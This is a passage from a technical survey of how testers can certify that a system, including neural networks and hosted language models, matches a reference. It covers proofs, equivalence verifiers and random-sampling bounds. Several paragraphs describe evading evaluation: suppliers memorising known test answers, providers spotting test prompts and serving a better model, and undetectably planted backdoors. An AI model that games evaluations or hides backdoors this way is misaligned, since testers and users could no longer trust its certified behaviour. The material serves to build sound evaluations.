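For the network with probabilities, the proof assumes that the internal state always stays close to a single state of the extracted machine. Some probability leaks to other states, which can reduce the correct action's lead over any other action by at most the amount leaked. Rounding can reduce the lead by up to twice the rounding error, because both actions' scores may be off. The network chooses the correct action as long as the original lead is greater than the sum of these two bounds.

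After the additional training, each of the main options in the arithmetic networks had a probability of more than 1 − 1.2 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, but the assumption covers whole runs, not single steps. If the leaks added up, they could outweigh the correct action's lead after about four million steps. Adding two numbers of about 1,400 digits can take that many steps, and adding two 5,000-digit numbers can take 50 million. The leaks may not add up in practice, but nobody has proved a bound that holds for runs of any length.

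Anyone who owns the network can avoid the problem by using the extracted machine instead, since the proof applies directly to that machine. A tester who has to certify the network itself needs one of the two assumptions, and so far the evidence for both comes from finite samples.

An earlier approach produced proofs about the trained network itself. According to Papazov and colleagues, Cai, Shin and Song showed in 2017 that a network can provably add and sort inputs of any length if it learns to break the task into recursive subprograms. The network's memory resets with each call to a subprogram, so errors cannot build up across calls. Each subprogram has only finitely many cases, so a tester can check them all. The method requires training examples that show when each subprogram begins and ends, and the tester must be able to run the subprograms separately.

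## Finite test sets for networks of known form

A tester who can't limit a system's states may still know what kind of formula it computes. For some kinds of formula, finitely many tests show that two systems agree on infinitely many inputs. The systems in this section have no memory. Each takes a list of numbers and returns one or more numbers.

### Polynomials and recursive programs

Suppose the reference and the system both compute polynomials in one variable of degree at most d. If they agree at d + 1 different points x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>d+1</sub>, they agree everywhere, because their difference is also a polynomial of degree at most d, and a nonzero polynomial of that degree has at most d roots. The limit on the degree is essential because a system of degree d + 1 could compute the reference plus (x − x<sub>1</sub>)(x − x<sub>2</sub>)…(x − x<sub>d+1</sub>). The added product is zero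 at every test point, so this system would pass all d + 1 tests without matching the reference elsewhere.

With many variables, certainty requires at least as many tests as the polynomial has possible coefficients. For 100 variables and a total degree of 20 (the largest sum of exponents in any term), that is more than 10<sup>22</sup> tests. Random testing needs far fewer. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, if the tester draws each variable independently from a set of S values, two different polynomials of total degree at most d agree on the test with probability at most d/S.

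The proof removes one variable at a time. Let j be the highest power of the first variable in the difference. The coefficient of that power is a polynomial in the other variables of degree at most d − j, so by the same argument with one variable fewer, it is zero with probability at most (d − j)/S. If it isn't zero, the difference is a polynomial of degree j in the first variable, and at most j of the S values make it zero, which has probability at most j/S. The two probabilities add up to at most d/S. With values from one to a million and d = 20, three independent tests miss a difference with probability at most 8 × 10<sup>−15</sup>.

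In 1978, William Howden applied this way of thinking to programs. He looked for classes of programs and a test set for each class, such that any two programs in the class that agree on the tests are equivalent. The tester then assumes that the unknown correct program belongs to the class. Howden's main theorem covers programs that perform sequences of computations on array elements.

*Verification by Testing for Recursive Program Schemes* (Le Métayer, Nicolas and Ridoux, 2000) does the same for recursive functions on whole numbers. The first level contains the functions that add a constant and those that always return the same constant. A function on the next level has a fixed value at 0, and each later value is found by applying a first-level function to the previous value. Higher levels repeat this construction. Two functions on level i are equal if they agree on 0, 1, …, i.

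They used this to prove that a program for reversing lists never changes a list's length. The program's code shows that the length of the result is a level-3 function of the length of the input. The function that returns its input unchanged is also on level 3, because each level contains the ones below, so four test lists, with lengths 0 to 3, are enough. The tests don't prove anything about the order of the elements, and finding the level requires reading the code.

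A much more general result covers formulas with r unknown parameters. Sontag's *For differential equations with r parameters, 2r+1 experiments are enough for identification* assumes that the formula is analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it around every point. Then, with probability one, 2r + 1 random tests distinguish every pair of parameter settings whose outputs differ on at least one input.

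The proof works by counting degrees of freedom. Two settings have 2r adjustable numbers between them. If they differ anywhere, they agree only on a thin set of inputs, so requiring a test to miss the difference removes one of that test's degrees of freedom. With 2r + 1 tests, the total loss exceeds the 2r degrees of freedom that the settings contribute. When one setting is a known reference, only r numbers are adjustable, and the same count gives r + 1 tests.

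A neural network with a smooth activation function such as tanh is analytic, so about a million random tests would be enough for a network with a million weights. But the theorem assumes exact measurements. Standard 64-bit arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits, and the outputs of two such networks can match to that precision on every test but differ a lot on inputs between the tests.

Sontag also shows that the theorem fails for functions that are smooth but not analytic. In one counterexample, the output is zero until the input exceeds an unknown threshold. Any two thresholds above the largest tested input give the same outputs on every test, so no finite set of tests can distinguish all thresholds. The most common kind of neuron has a threshold of this type.

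### A ridge between the tests

A ReLU network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative values with zero. The output layer omits this last step. The network therefore computes a piecewise linear function, whose graph is made of flat pieces joined at kinks.

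The difference between two ReLU networks can be zero almost everywhere without being zero everywhere. Let s be the first input. Three neurons can compute

(h/w) × [ReLU(s − a + w) − 2 ReLU(s − a) + ReLU(s − a − w)].

This function is zero up to s = a − w, rises to h at s = a, falls back to zero at s = a + w and stays there. Because it doesn't depend on the other inputs, it forms a ridge across the whole input space.

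Any finite test set contains only finitely many values of s, so a ridge always fits in a gap between them. A million tests on inputs between 0 and 1 leave a gap of at least about one millionth. If the system is the reference plus a ridge in that gap, it passes every test but is wrong by h inside the gap, and h can be arbitrarily large. In a network with several hidden layers, one extra neuron in each later layer can carry the ridge to the output. Knowing the architecture is therefore not enough to certify the system if the architecture has room for three neurons that the reference doesn't need.

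If the system may have even one more neuron than the reference, no finite test set can prove that the two match exactly. Suppose the reference contains the neuron ReLU(s), where s may now be any weighted sum of the inputs. The system can replace it with 2 ReLU(s + w) − ReLU(s + 2w), which uses two neurons and gives the same value except where s lies between −2w and 0. For a small enough w, no test falls in that strip. The error is at most w times the neuron's outgoing weight, so it may not matter to a tester who allows a small tolerance.

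### Limiting how fast the difference can change

A ridge of height 1 in a gap of one millionth has a slope of two million. The tester can rule it out by assuming a limit on steepness. Let the distance between two inputs be the largest change in any single coordinate. The tester assumes that, from one input to another, the difference between the two networks' outputs changes by at most Λ times that distance.

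If the networks agree at a test point, their outputs at any other input differ by at most Λ times its distance from that point. To certify agreement within a tolerance t, the tester therefore needs every input to lie within t/Λ of a test point. The tester divides the unit cube into small cubes with sides of 2t/Λ and tests the centre of each. With v inputs, this takes (Λ/2t)<sup>v</sup> tests, with Λ/2t rounded up to a whole number. The table gives the number of tests for Λ = 10 and t = 0.1.

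| Inputs | Tests |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 312,500,000 |
| 784 | about 10<sup>1332</sup> |

MNIST's images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels each, so this certificate is infeasible even for a very small image classifier.

No arrangement of fewer than (Λ/2t)<sup>v</sup> tests can rule out a difference larger than t. Each test covers only the points within t/Λ of it, which form a cube of volume (2t/Λ)<sup>v</sup>, so fewer tests leave some point uncovered. The system and the reference could then differ by a pyramid-shaped function with its peak at that point and sides of slope Λ, which is zero at every test and exceeds t at the peak. ReLU networks can compute such functions.

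The tester also needs a value for Λ. Anyone who can read a network's weights can add up the absolute weights entering each neuron, take the largest sum in each layer, and multiply these together to get a valid limit for that network. Adding the limits for the two networks gives a value for Λ. But the limit grows quickly with depth. Ten layers, each with a largest sum of 3, give a limit of 59,049. Measuring slopes on a black box does not establish a limit, because the function can be steeper between the measured points.

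### When the tester can read the weights

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, give a polynomial-time method for exactly comparing two networks with one hidden layer when their weights are known. The method combines the networks into one that computes their difference. Each neuron in the combined network produces a kink along a flat boundary, where its weighted sum passes through zero. The method groups the neurons that share a boundary and checks whether their kinks cancel.

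If the kinks in any group do not cancel, the networks differ. If the kinks cancel in every group, the difference between the networks is a single flat piece, and v + 1 tests in general position determine whether it is zero. For 784 inputs, that is 785 tests. These tests are conclusive because checking the weights has already established that the difference has this form.

With two or more hidden layers, the problem becomes coNP-complete. It is easy to check whether two networks differ on a given input, but nobody knows an efficient method that can always prove that they agree on every input. For the idealised transformers discussed earlier, the same question is EXPSPACE-complete, which is harder still as far as anyone knows. The coNP-completeness proof turns a logical formula with v yes-or-no variables into a network with v inputs. This network returns zero everywhere except in small boxes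 around the lists of zeros and ones that make the formula true. It is therefore equivalent to the always-zero network exactly when nothing satisfies the formula, and deciding whether that is the case is a standard hard problem.

These networks also make black-box testing hard. For every list of v zeros and ones, some formula is true for that list only, so a fault can sit in any one of 2<sup>v</sup> separate boxes. With 784 inputs, a complete test set needs about 10<sup>236</sup> tests, one for each box, even though each faulty network needs only 3,921 neurons and no weight larger than 2. Combination locks play the same role for finite-state machines.

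The easy case of one hidden layer also depends on comparing exact outputs. Czumaj and Sohler (2025), in *Property Testing of Computational Networks*, consider networks that take inputs of zeros and ones and answer "yes" if the output is positive and "no" otherwise. They prove that deciding whether such a network ever answers "yes" is NP-hard, even with three hidden neurons. According to Stargalla and colleagues, Froese and colleagues had already proved a similar result for real-valued inputs.

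Allowing a tolerance does not make the general problem easier. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, proved that finding an input on which two ReLU networks differ by at least a given tolerance is NP-complete. For classifiers, it may be enough that the two networks give their highest score to the same label. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, showed that proving this is coNP-complete.

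### What equivalence verifiers can prove

These results concern the worst case, and programs called equivalence verifiers can still prove that some pairs of networks agree. These verifiers follow a whole region of inputs through both networks at once, so one calculation covers infinitely many inputs.

Early verifiers could handle only small networks. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues report that MILPEquiv, an existing tool that turned the comparison into an optimisation problem, worked on a pair of digit classifiers with 64-pixel inputs and 84 ReLU neurons in total. The first version of their own tool, NNEquiv, took 54,390 seconds (about 15 hours) on nine benchmark problems, and they then looked for ways to speed it up.

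Differential verification saves work by tracking the difference between the networks directly. Suppose a neuron multiplies an input between 0 and 10 by 1 in the original network and by 0.99 in the compressed one. Bounding the outputs separately shows only that one lies between 0 and 10 and the other between 0 and 9.9, so they could differ by 10. But the difference is 0.01 times the input, which is never more than 0.1. If a neuron's weighted sum can be positive or negative within the region, the verifier replaces the activation function, which has a kink at zero, with straight-line upper and lower bounds. If the final bounds are too loose, it splits the region in half and repeats the analysis on each half.

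VeryDiff, the tool that Teuber, Kern and colleagues built on this idea, proved more equivalences than the other verifiers they tried. The table counts the benchmark problems on which each tool proved that a network and its pruned version, which has parts removed to make it smaller, agree within a tolerance. The ACAS networks advise aircraft on avoiding collisions; the standard ones have five inputs and 300 neurons.

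| Tool | ACAS | MNIST digits |
|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 352 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 175 |
| Marabou | 110 | 10 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 0 |
| MILPEquiv | 16 | not compared |

On ACAS problems that both tools solved, VeryDiff was typically 15 times as fast as α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. On MNIST, α,β-CROWN found 110 differences and VeryDiff found 62. Each MNIST proof covers only small changes to one given image, or changes to selected pixels, rather than all images.

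Proving that two classifiers choose the same label on a large region is usually impossible, because pruning almost always changes some answers. Teuber, Kern and colleagues therefore suggest requiring the same label only where the reference is confident. Classifiers commonly convert scores to probabilities with the softmax formula. If the reference gives its chosen label a probability of at least 0.9, that label's score exceeds every other score by at least ln 9 ≈ 2.2. A compressed network whose scores are all within 1.09 of the reference's must then choose the same label.

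They tested this on networks that classify particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where pruning is attractive because answers have to be very fast. VeryDiff proved 77 cases and α,β-CROWN proved 18. The reference can be wrong even when its confidence is high, but a tester who already takes the reference as correct has accepted that risk.

Another way to weaken the claim is to allow a small share of exceptions. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) certifies that the two networks' outputs stay within a tolerance of each other on at least a given proportion of a region. Like VeryDiff, it computes linear upper and lower bounds on the difference. It then uses Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for how much the bounds vary, to put an upper limit on the share of inputs where the difference exceeds the tolerance. For pruned networks, it replaces missing neurons with zeros so that the layers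 still match.

The worked example has one input x, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and a tolerance of 0.5. The difference lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40. Bernstein's inequality guarantees that at least 23.6% of input values are within tolerance, compared with 13.9% for Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the variance. Calculating the share directly from the same bounds guarantees at least 77.8%, because the upper bound never exceeds 0.43 and the lower one falls below −0.5 only when x is less than −0.556. With hundreds of input variables, the exact share is much harder to calculate, so such inequalities become more useful.

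### Sampling weights instead of inputs

All these verifiers have to read every weight, but Czumaj and Sohler study testers that read only a small random sample. For networks with one hidden layer and inputs of zeros and ones, their procedure picks some input neurons and hidden neurons at random, reads the weights that connect them, and examines the resulting small network. It can tell a network that always answers "no" from one that is far from doing so. The number of weights it reads does not depend on the size of the network.

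The tester chooses two fractions, one of weights and one of inputs. A network is "far" from the reference if changing the first fraction of its weights cannot bring its disagreements with the reference down to the second fraction of inputs. For some networks that are far in this sense, finding a single "yes" with random inputs would take exponentially many tests.

The guarantee is still too weak to certify equivalence. If three neurons out of thousands produce a fault, changing their weights removes it, so the network counts as close to the reference and the procedure can accept it. Czumaj and Sohler also prove that every large enough network is close either to one that always answers "no" or to one that answers "yes" unless all inputs are zero. With 10,000 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, changing at most 6% of the weights makes the network match one of these two on 99% of inputs. The number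 of weights the procedure must read grows with the sixth power of the precision. For a fraction of 10%, it is a million times a further factor, which may be more than the whole network contains.

### Recovering a network from its answers

A tester who cannot read a network's weights can try to work them out from its outputs. In a network with one hidden layer, a straight line through the input space normally crosses each neuron's boundary once, and the output has a kink there. The tester can locate a kink by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Measuring the slope in every direction on both sides of the kink then gives the neuron's weights, apart from a scale factor and a sign that the rest of the network can compensate for.

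A recovered network is only a hypothesis, like a machine learned by L*, because the search may have missed a narrow ridge. It becomes a certificate if somebody can guarantee that the system has at most H hidden neurons and the tester has found H different boundaries, since every hidden neuron is then accounted for. If H is 100 and the tester has found only 97 boundaries, the other three neurons may do nothing, or they may form a ridge that the search missed.

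When the reference itself has H neurons with different boundaries, and each affects the output, the tester can choose all the tests in advance. Along a line that crosses all H boundaries, the reference's output has H + 1 straight pieces, and the tester checks two points in each. The reference's slope changes between neighbouring pieces, so a system that passes must have a kink there too. The system has at most H kinks, so it has exactly one between each pair of neighbouring pieces. Each of its straight pieces passes through two points where it matches the reference, so the two networks agree along the whole line.

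With v inputs, H(v − 1) + 1 suitably chosen lines in different directions are enough to extend this to the whole input space. Each of the system's boundaries meets every line at a point on one of the reference's H boundaries, so at least v of these points must lie on the same reference boundary. If those v points are in general position, they determine a flat boundary, so the two boundaries coincide. The kinks also have equal strength, so the difference between the networks has no kinks. Since the difference is also zero along all the lines, it is zero everywhere.

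For 100 neurons and 784 inputs, this takes about 16 million tests, compared with 10<sup>1332</sup> for the grid, and it certifies exact equivalence. But the system's answers must be exact, and it must accept inputs anywhere along the lines, not just valid pixel values. Even one spare neuron removes the guarantee. The argument does not apply to deeper networks, where the boundaries of later neurons bend whenever they cross those of earlier ones.

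## Certifying a low rate of disagreement by random sampling

A certificate of exact equivalence depends on an assumption about the system, because it must rule out every fault, however narrow. A tester who can tolerate a small share of wrong answers needs no such assumption if the tests are drawn independently from a stated distribution. When both systems give repeatable answers, each input either reveals a disagreement or doesn't, so the tester can use the number of disagreements in the sample to calculate an upper bound on the disagreement rate at a chosen confidence level.

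### How many tests are enough

Let p be the true disagreement rate. One random test finds no disagreement with probability 1 − p, and N independent tests find none with probability (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. If p is ε or more, this is at most (1 − ε)<sup>N</sup>, which is less than e<sup>−εN</sup>. The tester wants it to be no more than the accepted failure probability δ, which is the case whenever

N ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε.

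If all N tests agree, the tester certifies that the disagreement rate is below ε.

For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, (ln 20)/0.001 is about 2,995.7, so 2,996 tests are enough. Solving (1 − ε)<sup>N</sup> ≤ δ without the approximation gives 2,995. Lowering δ to 0.001 increases the number of tests only to 6,905, but certifying a rate below one in a billion with δ = 0.05 takes about three billion.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same calculation to harmful answers from language models. AdvBench, a public benchmark, has 520 prompts. A model that responds harmfully to one prompt in a thousand has a 59.4% chance of giving no harmful answers to 520 independent prompts. Finding no harmful answers on AdvBench supports only an upper limit of 0.57% on the model's rate of harmful answers.

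The failure probability δ describes the procedure, not the system that passed. Suppose a tester examines 1,000 systems, all with a disagreement rate of exactly 0.001. About 50 of them will pass, and all 50 certificates will be wrong. The number of wrong certificates a tester issues depends on how many bad systems people submit, which the formula doesn't take into account.

### When a test fails

A single disagreement disproves exact equivalence, but the rate may still be low. After one disagreement in 2,995 tests, a tester can certify a rate below 0.0016. To certify 0.001 while allowing for one disagreement, the tester needs enough tests that a system with a rate of 0.001 would rarely produce so few:

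(1 − ε)<sup>N</sup> + Nε(1 − ε)<sup>N−1</sup> ≤ δ.

The smallest N that satisfies this is 4,742. The table gives the number of tests for δ = 0.05. It is based on the Clopper–Pearson interval, which works for any number of disagreements.

| Rate to certify | No disagreement allowed | One allowed | Two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |

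The tester has to choose a column before starting. Suppose a tester plans 2,995 tests, sees one disagreement, and continues to 4,742 tests. A system with a disagreement rate of 0.001 passes the original plan with probability 5.0% and passes only after the extension with probability 2.6%, so the real failure probability is 7.6%.

Allowing one disagreement also makes good systems less likely to fail. A copy that disagrees with the reference on one input in 10,000 is well within the limit of 0.001, but it fails the 2,995-test plan about a quarter of the time. With 4,742 tests and one disagreement allowed, it fails 8% of the time.

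### What counts as one test

For a system with memory, a test is a whole input sequence after a reset, and it fails if any output differs from the reference's. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) uses windows of 262,140 tokens as tests, each containing about 43,700 events. A window passes only if the language model reads every event correctly. If 299 windows pass without a failure, this certifies that at least 99% of new windows would pass. The random seeds that generate the windows are fixed before the run.

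Those 299 windows contain about 13 million events, but only the windows count as independent tests, because reading errors in the same window may be related. If the errors were independent, 13 million correct readings would certify an error rate per event below about 2.3 × 10<sup>−7</sup>.

Benchmarks often have a similar problem because their writers produce many prompts from a few templates. Suppose 2,995 prompts come in groups of 25 that share a template, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1. The standard correction, which Kaur describes and treats as a rough guide, divides the number of prompts by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. This leaves an effective sample of about 880, which is enough to certify a rate of 0.0034 instead of 0.001. If all the prompts from a template passed or failed together, the 2,995 prompts would count as only about 120 tests.

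### When the size of the system matters

The number of random tests needed doesn't depend on the number of states or weights, because each test has probability p of landing on an input where the two systems disagree, however they work inside. For a language model with a window of 8,000 tokens, a complete test suite needed at least 10<sup>40,005</sup> inputs, even with a limit on depth. Certifying a disagreement rate below 0.001 takes 2,995 random prompts, the same number as for a turnstile. However, a fault on fewer than one input in a thousand can remain, as the Neural GPU's errors on long carries did.

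The argument assumes that the supplier fixed the system before the tester drew the tests. A supplier who has seen the suite can store the 2,995 correct answers and use a system that costs much less to run on every other prompt. A suite that the supplier may see in advance must therefore include, for every possible bad system, at least one test that the system fails.

Suppose there are H possible systems. Each bad one passes a random suite with probability at most e<sup>−εN</sup>, so the probability that at least one of them passes is at most H times as large. Keeping this below δ requires

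N ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ))/ε.

A billion 16-bit weights can take 2<sup>16,000,000,000</sup> combinations of values, so ln H is about 1.1 × 10<sup>10</sup>. With ε = 0.001, the bound is about 1.1 × 10<sup>13</sup> tests, which would take 350 years at a thousand tests a second. The δ term accounts for only 2,996 of those tests.

For small systems, a published test suite is practical. The turnstile controller with a spare byte has up to 512 states. For each state and input, it can produce any of three outputs and move to any of 512 states, so there are at most 1,536<sup>1,024</sup> such controllers. About 7.5 million random input sequences are enough to catch every controller with a disagreement rate of 0.001 or more, even if the supplier knows all the sequences in advance. Testing for exact equivalence took at least 10<sup>154</sup> inputs.

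### Counting behaviours instead of systems

Counting weight settings exaggerates the problem, because many settings give the same answers. For systems that answer yes or no, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures the variety of behaviour directly. It is the size d of the largest set of inputs such that, for each of the set's 2<sup>d</sup> subsets, some possible system disagrees with the reference on exactly the inputs in that subset.

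*Notes on CSPs and Polymorphisms* (2022) gives a sufficient number of tests in terms of d:

N ≥ max((4/ε) log<sub>2</sub>(2/δ), (8d/ε) log<sub>2</sub>(13/ε)).

With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this is about 109,000 tests for each unit of d.

The proof uses a hypothetical second random suite of the same size. A system with a disagreement rate of at least ε would normally fail at least εN/2 of the tests in the second suite. If it passed the whole first suite, all its failures among the 2N tests landed in the second. Each failure was equally likely to land in either suite, so the probability of this is at most 2<sup>−εN/2</sup>. The tester needs to add up this probability only over the different patterns of failure possible on 2N inputs. The number of patterns grows roughly as the d-th power of N, even if there are infinitely many systems.

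A large d also requires many tests. Suppose only d inputs ever occur, all equally common, and every pattern of agreement and disagreement with the reference is possible on them. A supplier who has seen the tests can choose a system that agrees with the reference on every tested input and disagrees on all the rest. If the suite covers half of the inputs, this system passes and is wrong half the time. To keep the rate of disagreement below 0.001, the suite has to cover more than 99.9% of the inputs.

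The VC bound improves on 1.1 × 10<sup>13</sup> tests only if d is below about 100 million. For a billion 16-bit weights, d could be as high as 16 billion, because producing every pattern on d inputs takes at least 2<sup>d</sup> different systems. To use the VC bound, the tester has to know the architecture well enough to justify a much lower d, which is again an assumption about the inside of the box.

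### Sampling in place of equivalence queries

A learner such as L* also fits its models to earlier test results, since every counterexample changes the next model. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, replaced each of the learner's equivalence queries with random tests. For the i-th query, the number of tests is

(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2),

rounded up. The extra term halves the permitted risk each time. A bad model passes the i-th check with probability at most δ/2<sup>i</sup>, and these risks add up to no more than δ, however many models the learner proposes.

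With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the first check takes 3,689 tests and the tenth takes 9,928. If the tester used 2,995 fresh tests each time and a learner proposed ten bad models in a row, the probability of accepting one of them could be about 40%.

The tester doesn't need a bound on the number of states in the system, but sampling supports a weaker conclusion than a true equivalence query. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) explains that a learner with exact queries ends with an exactly correct model, while a learner that relies on sampling can stop at a model that still contains an error. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2023) limits the number of rounds because the learner might never stop if no finite-state machine matches the system.

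A tester who already has a reference gains nothing from this detour, because comparing the system with the reference directly takes only 2,995 tests.

Fraser and Walkinshaw, in *Behaviourally Adequate Software Testing*, use a learned model to judge the test set itself. Their example is a program that sorts people by body mass index. It should classify values from 18.5 up to 25 as normal, but a bug ends the normal range at 21. Five tests take every path through the code and the program passes all five, but nobody could work out the categories from those five answers.

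One paper proposes a method in which a learner builds a model from one random test set, and a second random test set measures how often the model is wrong. If the error rate is low enough, the first set counts as approximately adequate. The paper warns that both samples can miss behaviour that depends on very specific inputs. To address this, it requires tests that run all of the code, which a tester can't check on a black box.

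### Which inputs the tester draws

The certified rate applies to the distribution that produced the tests. *Lumos* (2025), a system for certifying applications built on language models, makes the distribution part of the claim. A specification might state a distribution of prompts that tend to elicit harm and require safe responses to at least 99% of prompts drawn from it. The tester draws independent prompts from that distribution and calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval for the rate of safe responses.

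If customers send a different mix of inputs from the one tested, the guarantee weakens by a factor that can sometimes be calculated. Suppose no input is more than c times as common in use as in testing. Each input on which the systems disagree then contributes at most c times as much to the disagreement rate in use, so that rate is at most cε. If 1% of the test prompts are in Polish, a customer who writes only in Polish has c = 100, provided that the customer's prompts are typical of the Polish prompts in the test. A certified rate of 0.001 then guarantees this customer only a rate below 0.1. Certifying 0.001 for this customer using the same mix of test prompts would take 299,572 tests. If some of the customer's inputs can never occur in testing, no value of c is large enough.

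The length of the test sequences matters as much as their topic. If the tester draws sequences of at most 50 inputs, the turnstile that stops charging after 100 inputs will pass every time, and the certificate will be correct for sequences of up to 50 inputs. If the tester instead draws lengths evenly from 1 to 200 and chooses coins and pushes at random, nearly half the tests will expose the fault.

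Kaur measured how much two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, differ from ordinary use, comparing prompts by shared words and by sentence embeddings, which represent meaning as lists of numbers. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 and 0.19 to each other, but only 0.057 and 0.055 to 9,089 real user queries. The benchmarks may still be good tests of behaviour under attack, since real attacks may resemble them more closely than ordinary queries do. But a tester who uses such prompts to compare two models can't apply the resulting disagreement rate to everyday requests without a further assumption.

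Each test must also end. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies a gatekeeper who decides whether programs may run, and proves that no fixed time limit and no finite set of test inputs is enough for every program. Like the counting turnstile, a program can delay a forbidden action until just after the limit. Another can answer every input promptly except one, on which it runs forever.

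A time limit can also make equivalent behaviour look different. If two runs publish the same value, one at step 3 and the other after step 100, a tester who compares only what was published by step 100 will see an output in the first run and none in the second. Comparing the outputs in order and ignoring their timing avoids this false alarm, but then the tester can't tell a slow system from one that has stopped.

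Random programs rarely delay a violation for long, but it is easy to write one that does. Pérez-Acle ran 2.2 million randomly generated programs, and only 1.6% of them ever performed the forbidden action. Among the longest programs that did, a limit of 8 steps missed 30.2%, a limit of 32 steps missed 0.2%, and limits of 128 steps or more missed none. These facts don't establish how often a trained or compressed network would have a delayed fault.

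### Faults that are rare in tests and common in use

A large c can arise without bad intent. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers tested it on data with very little snow. A customer in a snowy region drives in snow on almost every trip. Similarly, a language model's test prompts may contain hardly any toxic language, while some of its users write that way most of the time.

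Suppose a fault affects a share a of the inputs in testing and a share b in use. Srivastava compares two systems, one without the fault and one that gives a wrong answer on every affected input. The tester runs N random tests and estimates the disagreement rate in use. Whatever method the tester uses, the expected error of the estimate is at least

(b/4)(1 − a)<sup>N</sup>

for at least one of the two systems. (Srivastava's more general version also multiplies by the difference in average loss between affected and unaffected inputs, which is 1 here.)

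Let a be 0.0001 and b be 0.5. With 2,995 tests, the bound is 0.125 × 0.741, or about 0.093. So for one of the systems, the estimate is off by more than nine percentage points on average, even though that many tests is enough to certify a disagreement rate of 0.001 on the test distribution.

The reason is that all 2,995 tests miss the affected inputs with probability 74%. When that happens, both systems give the same answers, so the tester arrives at the same estimate for both. But their true rates are 0 and 0.5, and no single number is close to both. This argument gives a bound twice as large as Srivastava's, whose proof loses a factor of two by turning the estimate into a choice between the two systems.

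Srivastava also considers an adaptive tester, who chooses each input after seeing the earlier answers. Here the affected inputs form a random set that contains any given input with probability a. As long as no test has hit the set, the answers hold no clue to where it is, so choosing inputs cleverly doesn't help. The bound on the expected error is

(a/4)(1 − Na).

For the same a and N, this is only about 0.000018. The two bounds differ by a factor of more than 5,000 because the adaptive one contains a where the passive one contains b. Srivastava explains that a random set covers, on average, the same share a of any distribution, including that of real use. The adaptive construction therefore doesn't by itself create a fault that is rare in testing and common in use. It shows that a rare fault can be hard to find, but a fault that is equally rare in use does little damage on average.

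Faults that a supplier hides on purpose are harder to detect. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a supplier can hide differences between two models from every efficient black-box tester.

All these results concern the worst case, and Srivastava says they don't imply that ordinary trained models behave this way. The bound applies to a tester who doesn't know what to look for. In the snow example, if the supplier is honest and the tester knows that a customer drives in snow, drawing more tests from snowy conditions removes the problem.

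Knowing which inputs could cause failures also reduces the number of tests needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) describes a safety monitor whose inputs are usually small numbers. It can fail only on inputs of 50 or more, which make up 0.57% of real inputs. Certifying an overall failure rate below 0.0001 would take 29,956 random tests. But if the tester can prove that the program never fails on smaller inputs, they only need to show that it fails on less than about 1.75% of the larger ones, which takes about 170 random tests drawn from that range. Ray and Thakkar's tool, DiSE, finds such proofs by analysing the source code, so a tester with only black-box access needs someone else to supply the proof.

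### Private tests, real requests and repeated checks

Keeping the suite private until the supplier has finalized the system brings the number of tests back down to 2,995. The number rises to about 7,600 if the supplier may submit up to 100 versions for testing on the same private suite and learns only whether each one passed. Until one passes, every reply is the same, so the supplier's strategy determines all 100 versions in advance. The tests must then rule out at most 100 bad systems, which takes ln(100/0.05)/0.001 tests. If the tester also reveals which prompts failed, the supplier can correct just those answers, so the next version must be tested on new prompts.

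A test suite for a hosted model is private only until its first use, because the provider receives every prompt. Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep test suites under controlled access, and that testers publicly register their sampling plan and pass mark before they begin. Registration prevents testers from extending the suite after an unwelcome result.

A customer can test with real past requests, picking them at random and sending each one to both the reference and the hosted model. This makes c equal to 1 for the period the requests come from. The prompts also look like ordinary traffic, so the provider is less likely to recognise a test and answer it with a better model. The customer needs access to a trusted copy of the reference, at least for a few thousand requests.

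An average over all requests can hide a problem that affects only some users. If a department sends 1% of a company's requests, the company's overall rate can be below 0.001 while nearly a tenth of the department's answers are wrong. The company can instead certify each department separately. With 20 departments and a total failure probability of 0.05, this takes about 6,000 tests per department, or 120,000 in total.

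Past requests may also differ from future ones. If the total variation distance between the two distributions is τ, the disagreement rate can rise by at most τ. This follows from Srivastava's remark about using an approximate distribution of real use. For example, a certified rate of 0.001 and a τ of 0.02 guarantee a rate below 0.021 on future requests. Unlike the factor c, this bound works even if some future requests could never have occurred before, but even a small τ can be much larger than the certified rate.

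A certificate for a hosted model also goes out of date when the provider changes the model. If the tester repeats the check every month with 2,995 new tests, a model with a disagreement rate of 0.001 has a 46% probability of passing at least one of twelve checks. To keep the total risk δ at 0.05 for as long as the checks continue, the tester can use Angluin's schedule, which requires 11,314 tests in the twelfth month. Reducing the allowed risk more slowly, to δ/(i(i + 1)) in month i, also keeps the total within δ and requires only 8,046 tests in the twelfth month.

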